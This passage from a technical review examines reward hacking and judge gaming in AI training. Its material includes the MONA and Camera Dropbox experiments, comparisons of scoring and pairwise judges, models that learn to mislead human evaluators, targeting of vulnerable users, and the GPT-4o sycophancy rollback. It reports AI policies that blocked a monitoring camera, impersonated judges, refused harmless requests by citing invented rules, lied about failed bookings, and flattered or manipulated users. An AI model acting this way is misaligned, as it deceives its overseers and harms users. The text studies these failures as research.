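The ordinarily trained model scored higher than a model can without information about nationality, yet a monitor that looked for references to nationality almost never flagged it. Its summaries conveyed nationality through their tone. It wrote a favourable summary for a Welsh teacher and a doubtful one for an English teacher with identical finances. When Farquhar and colleagues swapped the nationalities, this model's score fell sharply. The swap did not change MONA's score, which stayed near the best a model can do without the information.

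The third experiment is closest to signal tampering. In a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want it to deliver one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the delivery. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can deliver two. With accurate approval, the myopic agent delivered one box, and blocking the camera became more common as agents were trained to optimize over longer time horizons.

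Farquhar and colleagues tested whether a shorter horizon works only by making the trick harder to discover. They started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training removed this behaviour. This is good evidence that the method changes what training favours as well as what the agent tries.

### What the overseer must not see

MONA fails if the approval depends on what actually happens after the action. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval of each summary on the decision that a frozen copy of a model made from it. The policy being trained could no longer coordinate with its future self, but it learned to coordinate with the frozen model, and nationality reappeared in the summaries.

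A better-informed overseer can cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who consults a prediction market on whether each summary will lead to a high score. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict success, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it works. In the designs they rank safest, the overseer judges an action only by whether it would help the overseer finish the task, or by whether the overseer can see why it is useful. At the other extreme, an overseer who waits for the final reward and passes it back has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

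Keeping outcomes out of the training signal is in some tension with using a well-informed judge as the standard for persuasion. A homeowner who sees how a new boiler performs over a year is harder to fool about it. But training that rewards advice for its results a year later can also reinforce advice that works by changing the homeowner during that year. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to leave outcomes out and deal with single-step deception by other means, such as better tools for overseers.

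MONA does not prevent sycophancy, because a flattering answer is a hack that takes only one step. Similarly, in the second step of the programming experiment, the model could have written a program that just listed the expected answers to its own tests. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately, though this may severely restrict very capable systems.

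The drawback is that the agent also fails to learn good strategies that its overseer cannot understand. The standard example is move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought it was a blunder, and an overseer would probably have discouraged it. However, if approval accurately measures how well a given expert would do from the next state on, the trained policy earns at least as much reward as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought more monitoring was enough.

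In those experiments the approval came from a known good policy or a fixed rating model. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested a learned overseer instead. In data released by the original team, the agent ended up blocking the camera in 91.5 per cent of cases under ordinary training. Under MONA it never did, and it behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as approval. The best agent never hacked but behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, against roughly a million in the original work, and mostly failed at the task, so the experiment is a poor test of whether a learned overseer can be fooled.

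### What a comparing judge would have to do

Both methods can use comparisons, but they restrict what the judge compares. With decoupled approval, the policy would draw three actions, one to carry out and two for the judge to compare. The judge would have to imagine the consequences of those two, since neither has been carried out. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this makes approval harder to give. Comparing two finished runs would be easier, but an agent that tampered during one of them could alter the verdict on that run.

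Tampering also looks different when the record holds verdicts, because nobody can add 3 to a win. Suppose the agent tampers in a fraction p of steps, and each time the log simply names the first draft as the winner. If the developer shuffles the drafts, a true preference of 70 per cent becomes

0.7 (1 − p) + 0.5 p,

or 60 per cent when p is one half. The signal weakens, but it still points towards the better draft. If tampering reverses the verdicts instead, the recorded preference P̃ satisfies

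P̃ − 1/2 = (1 − 2p)(P − 1/2).

Once the agent tampers more than half the time, training pushes towards the worse draft. This reversal hurts some answers and helps others, so it violates the assumption behind the proof.

In a preference-based version of MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), the judge would compare two possible next steps from the same point in a task, without seeing where either led. Training would credit each step only with the result of its own comparison. Training a chatbot on single answers already works this way. Training it on comparisons of whole conversations doesn't, because preferring a conversation would also reinforce any disparaging remarks the chatbot had made in it months earlier.

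A comparison also gives no natural way to add the immediate reward to the judge's approval. The developer must either let the judge weigh both or decide how much to add to the immediate reward when an action wins the comparison.

The judge's own training data can undo this separation. A preference model trained on verdicts about complete conversations may have learned which early remarks tend to help a conversation win months later. If disparaging remarks tend to help, the model would favour them for that reason, even when asked to compare only two remarks. To avoid this, the developer would have to train it on people's views of the remarks themselves, collected before anyone knew which conversation had won.

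## Experiments on whether a comparing judge is harder to game than a scoring judge

Neither decoupling nor MONA stops a policy from winning verdicts by persuading the judge, so a lot depends on how easily the judge is persuaded. Several groups have trained policies against both scoring and comparing judges, with conflicting results. On mathematics problems, the policy learned to fool the comparing judge faster than the scoring judge. Comparing judges did better in image generation and safety training. In a study of general instruction-following, policies learned to exploit both kinds of judge.

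Each experiment uses a fixed model as the judge and gives the policy no access to the record of its verdicts. The results therefore concern persuasion and have little bearing on signal tampering or judge shifting. Some experiments change whether the judge reads one answer or two, some change how the algorithm turns the judge's output into a reward, and some change both.

### Mathematics problems with known answers

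Kenton and colleagues used competition-style problems with reference answers, in a set-up they built mainly to test debate between models. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge solved about two-thirds of the problems when it attempted them itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook it, so the judge was supervising a more capable model for most of the training.

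In the scoring version, the judge reads a problem and one solution and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently, and the reward is the share of favourable verdicts, so six out of eight earns 0.75. Training never uses the reference answers. Kenton and colleagues use them only to check the judge, with a measure called the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

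MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.61. If the policy then learns to make all its solutions look convincing, the judge might accept 69 of the correct ones and 27 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy would fall from 84 to 72 per cent, but its MCC would fall much further, to 0.20. Kenton and colleagues treat a fall in MCC during training as reward hacking.

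By that measure, the policy hacked the scoring judge. Its reward kept rising while the MCC fell, and its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent, then declined. Training directly on the reference answers reached 77.3 per cent. The policy had learned to add commentary that impersonated the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions included such commentary. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

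In the comparing version, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked the one it preferred. The winner received a reward of 1 and the loser 0. The policy hacked this judge faster than it hacked the scoring judge. Kenton and colleagues conclude that comparisons trained the policy towards the judge's preferences more efficiently, but did not help the judge tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, because the judge chose solutions for reasons other than correctness.

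One possible reason is that a comparison can reward correctness only when exactly one of the two solutions is correct. If the policy solves a problem with probability q, this happens in a share 2q(1 − q) of pairs, which is 42 per cent when q is 0.7 and about 10 per cent when q is 0.95. In the other pairs, both solutions are right or both are wrong, but the judge must still pick a winner, so layout or a confident tone can decide which one gets the whole reward. A scoring judge can give two correct solutions full marks, which favours neither. Kenton and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the problem should be worst in tasks where answers are simply right or wrong.

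The pairwise result comes from a preliminary experiment, and Kenton and colleagues did not study in detail what the policy learned. The experiment used the full dataset for training, whereas the main experiments kept half the problems for validation. The amount of data matters because the scoring policy's reward climbed faster when it trained on a fifth of the usual problems. Kenton and colleagues therefore compared the pairwise run with a scoring run that also used the full dataset, apparently with seven votes per solution instead of eight so that both runs used the same number of judgements. The comparison is reasonably fair, but it is weak evidence for a general claim about comparing judges.

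### Turning one judge's scores into win rates

Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with image generation. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an openly available image model, on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt. Training on scores from one judge, UnifiedReward, produced the darkened images described earlier, and scores from another produced the over-saturated ones, with quality collapsing at around step 160. Training on win rates from a pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think, avoided both problems.

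That comparison changes both the judge and the form of feedback, so Wang and colleagues added a control. They kept UnifiedReward's scores but rewarded each image by the share of the other seven images it outscored. The drift towards darkness was much weaker, even though no judge looked at two images together.

| Training signal | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 6.13 |
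| UnifiedReward's scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 6.31 |
| The same scores turned into win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 | 6.52 |

UniGenBench and GenEval test how faithfully an image follows its prompt. Replacing the scoring judge with the pairwise one raised results on UniGenBench by 5.8 points, but only 0.7 points of that gain came from turning the scores into win rates. The other 5.1 points came with the change to the pairwise judge, which may have been better in general or may have benefited from seeing two images together.

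The evidence that win rates reduced hacking is a set of sample images that Wang and colleagues selected. None of the numbers in the table reflects the hacking. Even the aesthetic score, which comes from a model not used in training, went up in the run whose images turned dark.

The paper attributes the benefit to better treatment of near-ties, but win rates also magnify small differences between images. Suppose seven of the eight images have almost identical scores, while the eighth scores far higher by using an exploit. With scores as the reward, the eighth image gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4. With win rates, the eighth gets 1.5, and the lowest of the other seven gets −1.5 despite being barely different from the rest. In this case, converting scores to win rates helps by limiting the reward for a very large lead, but it makes the treatment of near-ties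 worse. The control shows that changing the form of the reward reduced the dark drift, but not which of these effects was responsible.

Wang and colleagues also reversed a random 10 per cent of the pairwise verdicts during training, which lowered the UniGenBench score by only 1.5 points. This shows that the method can tolerate random errors in the judge's verdicts, but not necessarily systematic bias.

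### How much a limit on the reward explains

Fu and colleagues more directly tested the effect of limiting large leads, using text. Their reward model always scores responses one at a time, and they varied only the formula that turns its scores into rewards. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model from Google, with PPO for one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, then compared the trained model's responses with those it gave before reinforcement learning.

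| Reward given to the policy | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation either side of its running average | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Implied probability of beating a reference response | 70.8% |

Training on the raw score ruined the model. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, one policy trained this way produced a string of technical and cosmic phrases with almost no meaning.

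The second row shows that limiting the reward is not enough by itself, probably because the clipping range follows the running average, so the ceiling rises as the policy inflates its scores. Rescaling between the minimum and maximum, which also uses a moving range, worked for one pass through the data, but its win rate fell during a second. The version with a reference response kept its win rate. A fixed ceiling on the raw score also reduced hacking.

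When Fu and colleagues applied the same S-shaped function to the raw score, without subtracting the reference response's score, the results were much worse. One reference response per prompt was enough to get the benefit. They also found that the reward model's implied preferences matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts fairly well up to a probability of about 80 per cent but became unreliable above that, which supports their case for a reward that flattens out.

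Much of the benefit attributed to comparing judges can therefore appear with a judge that never compares anything, though how much depends on the training algorithm. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, the win rate under the raw score fell from about 68 to 52 per cent during training. With the limited reward it also fell, but ended near 62 per cent. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw score did slightly better than the limited reward, at 84 per cent compared with 81. GRPO already rescales rewards within each group, so limiting them may have less effect. Since the image experiments also used a form of GRPO, a limit on the reward may explain only part of their result.

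### Reading one answer or two

Neither of these reward conversions gives the judge a second answer to read. Paulus and colleagues come closest to testing that change alone, in their experiment with an attacker that rewrites requests and a defender that answers them. They used Qwen2.5-7B as the defender and Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, and ran two versions of the training. Both used the same DPO-based method, in which the defender learned from pairs of responses with one marked as better. In one version the judge read the two responses together, while in the other it scored each separately and the higher-scoring response was marked as better.

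The comparing judge also gives scores, so the two versions differ less than it may seem. In the sample prompt, it is told to score each response from 0 to 10, but it sees both responses when it does so.

| Test of the trained defender | Responses judged together | Responses judged separately |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, successful attacks | 4.7% | 14.1% |
| WildJailbreak, successful attacks | 8.5% | 30.8% |
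| DAN, successful attacks | 10.3% | 20.7% |
| Arena-Hard, usefulness score | 61.3 | 56.3 |

The first three rows give the share of adversarial prompts that led to a harmful response, as judged by GPT-4o. Judging responses separately made the defender less safe, and also less useful on Arena-Hard.

These large differences are the best evidence here that seeing two answers together helps a judge. It is less clear that the comparing judge was harder to game. Policies trained with separate scores earned higher rewards on validation prompts but did worse on the benchmarks, which Paulus and colleagues interpret as a sign of reward hacking. But as they note, a different judge produced the rewards in each version. A less accurate judge would also train a worse defender, even if the defender never learned to exploit it. Tracking the judge's errors during training, as Kenton and colleagues did, would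 help to distinguish reward hacking from the effects of a less accurate judge.

The same judge also trains the attacker, which further complicates the comparison. If separate scoring produces a weaker attacker, the defender has less to learn from, and some of the difference in safety would come from that rather than from how the judge evaluated the defender. In another test, keeping the attacker fixed raised the rate of successful WildJailbreak attacks from 8.5 to 16.6 per cent, so the attacker's quality does affect the defender's safety.

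The advantage also depended on the training algorithm. When Paulus and colleagues trained with GRPO, a pairwise judge again improved safety, but usefulness dropped noticeably. They prioritized usefulness, so they kept the scoring judge for their main GRPO results.

### Judges that reason before deciding

The judge's quality may matter more than whether it compares or scores. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their scoring judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, the policy hacked it faster. When Paulus and colleagues replaced their 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one, the smaller judge gave higher rewards, which they interpret as a possible warning sign of hacking.

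*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tests the effect of letting judges reason, for both scoring and comparing judges. It uses gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the "gold-standard" judge. This model labels a large set of responses, and smaller Qwen3 models learn to reproduce its labels, some by scoring responses from 0 to 9 and others by comparing pairs of responses. A policy then trains against one of the smaller judges, and the gold-standard judge evaluates the trained policy.

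Scoring judges that gave a mark immediately were easy to exploit. Most policies eventually earned the top mark of 9 from the judge they trained with, while their marks from the gold-standard judge fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed this decline but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't prevent it either.

Scoring judges that reasoned first seemed to solve the problem, but the best policy trained with them, which started from Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to deceive the gold-standard judge. The policies' scores from that judge rose slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps, then much faster. When the researchers read the best policy's outputs, they found that it refused harmless requests, such as one for a short essay on habits that lead to success. It cited an invented rule that forbade the request and added a favourable assessment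 of its own refusal. The researchers rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to warn it about this pattern, but it continued to give such outputs high marks.

The pairwise judges followed the same pattern, although the non-reasoning judge still matched 90.0 per cent of the gold-standard judge's choices, compared with 94.8 per cent for the reasoning judge.

The researchers also tested policies from both kinds of training on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a policy's answers with a baseline model's. The table includes o3, a leading OpenAI model of 2025, for reference.

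| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a 4B reasoning judge that scores | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compares | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |

These policies won by deceiving GPT-4.1; an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 did not become as capable as o3. The rise from 39.1 to 86.2 per cent on hard prompts is therefore not evidence in favour of comparisons. It also doesn't show that comparing judges are easier to deceive, because the two training judges differed in size. The researchers tried only one size of pairwise judge and one starting policy because training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long.

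The second policy learned to praise itself and to add requirements that the user had never stated, which its own answer met and the rival's might not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's real wishes and so favoured the deceptive answer. This is a real case of one answer damaging the judge's reading of another, which the extra term c(y, y') in the modified Bradley–Terry formula describes.

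Agreement with the gold-standard judge poorly predicted how well a judge would hold up in training. On an agreement measure where 100 is perfect, the 14B non-reasoning scorer reached 87.8 and the 4B reasoning scorer 85.9, yet the policies trained with the 14B scorer were the ones whose gold-standard scores fell. Some other reasoning judges learned only from the gold-standard judge's scores, without its written reasoning, and policies trained with them also ended in ordinary reward hacking.

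*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* concludes that access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning is essential to the good results. One possible reason is that a judge trained to imitate that reasoning also learns its blind spots, so tricks that work on one judge work on the other. If so, the reasoning judges may have been no harder to game, and the gold-standard marks just stopped revealing the policy's tricks.

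### What could account for the conflicting results

Only the mathematics experiment has an answer key, so it is the only one where a persuasive response can't distort the measure of hacking. The others rely on model judges or on people looking at samples, and the gold-standard judge's failure shows how unreliable a model judge can be. The risk is probably lower in the safety experiment, because GPT-4o only had to decide whether a response was harmful, which is easier than judging its overall quality. The best measurement of hacking therefore comes from the preliminary pairwise run, which is one of the smallest experiments.

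The tasks also differ in how often two answers are equally good, which could matter. Two solutions to a mathematics problem are often equally correct, whereas two images or two ways of deflecting a harmful request usually differ at least a little in quality. A forced choice therefore wastes fewer comparisons on images and harmful requests.

The judge's strength relative to the policy could also explain part of the conflict. Comparisons helped when a 32-billion-parameter judge supervised a 7-billion-parameter defender, and hurt when the judge was weaker than the policy at the task. This fits the idea that seeing a good answer helps a judge spot a bad one only if the judge can recognise the good one. But there are too few experiments to separate the effect of the judge's strength from that of the task.

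Fu and colleagues also compare the policy's answers with a fixed reference response. Gains level off against a fixed reference, but not against a rival that improves with the policy. In the pairwise experiments, both answers come from the policy being trained or a slightly older average of it, so the protection that Fu and colleagues found may not carry over.

A more decisive experiment would use one judge and one task with an answer key, and separately vary whether the judge sees one solution or two at a time and whether the reward depends on which solution wins. Kenton and colleagues have run two of the four combinations, scoring one solution at a time and picking a winner from two. One missing run would score solutions separately and reward whichever scored higher, as in the control for image generation. The other would show the judge two solutions together but let it accept or reject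 each, so that two correct solutions could both receive the full reward. If hacking were fast in the first missing run and slow in the second, the cause would be the forced choice of a winner, and showing the judge two solutions could still be worthwhile.

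## What happens when models are trained on people's verdicts

The judges in those experiments were all models, and a trick that fools a model may not fool a person. The evidence on people comes from a study with paid evaluators, simulations of chatbot users, and an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew within days. Nearly all of it concerns persuasion, and there is much less on whether a model can gradually change the people who judge it.

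### Approval without accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of about the same size wrote programs for difficult problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

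The training signal came from automatic stand-ins for human judges. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. The first imitated people's evaluations of answers and the arguments for them. The second learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see replies from two models and pick the better one. There was too little human data to do the same for programs, so the model earned a reward when its program passed the two simplest tests. This is roughly how people check code, since evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

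Wen and colleagues then asked 45 people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The 35 who judged answers to reading questions had three minutes for each. The other 10, all students with Python experience, judged programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code. Everyone earned more for correct judgements.

| Training signal | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
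|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model from evaluations of answers | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena comparisons | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three runs. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong outputs themselves became more convincing. In the first row, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

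Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The result also wasn't due to a few gullible people, since between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators got worse, depending on the run.

The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence than the original model, whose inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In one case the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up figures, and the evaluator explained that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators had to depend on their own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the original model's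 attempt.

This is evidence only of persuasion, because the models couldn't alter the record and no evaluator saw the same question twice. It is more worrying than a policy fooling its reward model, because the tricks worked on evaluators the policy had never trained against. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model misled people far less often, so the flawed feedback is the likely cause.

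Collecting the feedback as comparisons gave no visible protection. Acceptance of wrong answers to reading questions rose by 23.5 points with the Chatbot Arena reward model and by 24.1 with the other. This is only a rough comparison, because the two also differed in subject matter and raters. Both runs also turned the verdicts into a score before training the policy, so they don't show what would happen with a method that skips that step.

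The models were small, and Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill or study what happens when they have much more time. An evaluator with an hour per answer would presumably have caught more errors, but developers who need many thousands of verdicts can rarely spend an hour on each.

### What a judge cannot see

An evaluator with three minutes to read a long passage sees only part of the evidence. Lang and colleagues, who gave the example of the hidden error message, cite these results to support their theory. Another of their examples shows that an output can look better than it is even when the assistant hides nothing.

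Suppose a user asks an assistant to install a software package. The log shows an error if the installation fails, and no error if it succeeds or if the assistant never tries. An attempt succeeds half the time, and the user is 90 per cent sure that a log with no error means success.

| What the assistant does | Chance of a silent log | Chance the package is installed | User's average estimate of that chance |
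|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to install it | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| Does nothing | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Skipping the installation looks twice as good as attempting it. When Lang and colleagues ran this case with a simulated user, standard training produced an assistant that skipped it.

If the user is more suspicious and thinks a silent log means success only 10 per cent of the time, the trained assistant installs the package but prints a long, detailed log that the user would rather not have. Lang and colleagues compare this overjustification to a doctoral student who uses a whole weekly meeting to prove how hard they have worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

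One remedy is to give the training algorithm a model of what the user believes on seeing a silent log, so that it can interpret the user's choices correctly. This correction found the best behaviour in three of four small simulations where standard training had failed. It requires a good model of each judge's beliefs, and even a perfect model isn't enough if two outcomes always look identical to the user, because comparisons then can't show which one the user would want.

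The theory also covers DPO, because its implicit score rests on the same appearances as the judge's choices.

### How a taste for agreement becomes sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false, is the best-documented form of persuasion in language models. Earlier work found that it often increases after preference training but did not establish why. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a condition under which preference training should increase it.

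Take a prompt that contains a mistake. Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with the mistake, and let Δ be the average fitted score of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones. Under gentle training, the share of agreeing answers changes by about

p (1 − p) Δ / β,

where β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting policy. With p = 0.2, Δ = 0.4 and β = 1, agreement rises by about 6 percentage points. With p = 0.01 it rises by only 0.4 points, so a model that is already sure of its facts has little sycophancy for training to amplify.

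The gap Δ comes from comparisons in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the judges, Δ is the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. If judges prefer the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in every such pair, Δ is 0.405.

Because Δ averages log-odds, a few lopsided verdicts can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose agreeing answers beat nine out of ten corrections 60 per cent of the time, but lose 99 per cent of the time to the tenth, which is unusually good. The average log-odds are then

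(9 × 0.405 − 4.595) / 10 ≈ −0.1,

so gentle training on the fitted score makes the policy slightly less sycophantic. Yet agreeing answers still win 54 per cent of these comparisons overall. A method that rewards the win rate would therefore start by making the policy more sycophantic, although with enough training either method would discover the excellent correction. If the unusually good answer were a piece of flattery, the win rate would be the safer signal. Dropping the score can thus change the direction in which sycophancy first moves, and which way it moves depends on how the strong preferences are distributed.

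Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user above correction. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts.

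They then had a model generate several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher, and more truthful on the others. Preference training can therefore reduce sycophancy on some questions and increase it on others, though a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the version it started from.

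Judges may prefer agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second reason makes sycophancy worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the person with the mistaken belief is then also the judge. They haven't tested this, but it would be straightforward to test by having the original user and a stranger judge the same answers. Whether people judge answers to their own prompts doesn't depend on whether they give scores or comparisons. Users do so both when they give a thumbs-up and when they choose between two replies on Chatbot Arena.

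Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty for agreeing that would stop training from increasing agreement. To apply the penalty, a developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to express agreement in ways the detector misses.

### Targeting the users who can be swayed

User feedback is attractive to companies because it is free and plentiful. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined what a model might learn from it. They simulated users with other language models because experimenting on real people would have been expensive and, in some settings, unethical.

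The simulated users gave positive or negative feedback on single conversations, like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In each round, Williams and colleagues collected conversations with the current model and trained it further, using the best-rated ones as good examples and the worst-rated as bad examples. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), suits this kind of feedback because it doesn't need pairs of answers to the same prompt. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been safety-trained and behaved well in most of the tests.

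Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted approval for them. A booking assistant learned to say that a table was reserved when its booking tool had failed, because users couldn't see the error and rated the assistant lower for mentioning it.

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable and gave the model notes on each user's character. Even when only 2 per cent were vulnerable, the model learned to treat them differently. In one test, a chef called Mateo described losing his temper with his staff and his wife. The model suggested looking for the causes of his anger when the notes described him as independent. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff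 and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

#### How the safeguards fared

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the total. But it improved the model's results on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

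They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though none of the several versions they tried was clearly the best. But the booking assistant learned to get past the filter by talking users out of wanting a booking instead of lying about a failed one. When one user asked for a film festival pass and mentioned a worry about subtitles, the assistant said that subtitles can be tiring and that a shorter film might be a better start.

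Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the damage. The model that had learned to target 2 per cent of users scored no differently on them than it had before training. In a random sample of its conversations, about 98 per cent would also have looked normal.

#### What carries over to comparisons

Williams and colleagues expect similar results from any training method, because the flaw lies in the feedback. They saw the same pattern in preliminary tests with a second method. Neither method used paired comparisons, so these experiments don't settle whether the findings apply to methods that do.

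Targeting should carry over. Suppose vulnerable users prefer a manipulative reply to an honest one 90 per cent of the time, and everyone else prefers it 10 per cent of the time. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable and the policy can't tell who they are, the manipulative reply wins

0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 10% = 11.6%

of its comparisons, and training discourages it. If the policy can recognise the vulnerable users, the reply wins 90 per cent of its comparisons with them, and the other users' verdicts do nothing to discourage it there. Their small number only means that the policy meets fewer examples to learn from.

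The tricks a policy can learn therefore depend on the information it has about its judge. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on them on average. The exception is annotators who chat with the model themselves and may reveal something about their tastes. Meta used both kinds of annotator to train the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, according to *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026). Some ranked pairs of replies in finished conversations, while others held live conversations and judged the replies after each turn.

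The booking lie might do worse when users compare two replies. A user who reads "your table is booked" next to "the reservation system is down" has reason to doubt the first. As with other tricks, though, this protection weakens as the lie becomes more common, because both replies are then more likely to claim success.

One of the simulations comes close to judge shifting. Users asked whether to do something risky, such as skip a medication, and those who went ahead had a pleasant experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to play down the risks. The user's good mood, like other shared offsets, would cancel out if two replies to the same message were compared, but not if whole conversations were.

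### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some of these problems appeared in ChatGPT in late April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind the product. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) is the company's own account of what went wrong.

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that these changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought they had probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that removed only the ratings. The episode is therefore good evidence that training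 produced a sycophantic model, but weaker evidence that the ratings were the main cause.

The checks before launch did not stop the update. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small trial suggested that users liked it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

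Such trials routinely track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage, and users' preferences between answers shown side by side. The side-by-side comparisons did not prevent the launch, although OpenAI's account doesn't report their results separately. A more basic problem is that the trial relied on the same kind of judge as the training. If users' approval had taught the model to flatter, it was a poor way to detect the flattery. The expert testers were closer to an independent check, and they were the ones who noticed something.

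The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might reduce flattery that people come to regret, but long-term signals can also reward judge shifting.

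Nie and colleagues at Meta found user feedback such as thumbs and emoji reactions noisy even after heavy filtering, so they relied mainly on trained annotators who ranked pairs of replies. They used only two user signals, the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of the user continuing the conversation, and only to select training examples. They also discarded some pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emoji, so that the preference model wouldn't learn to reward those features.

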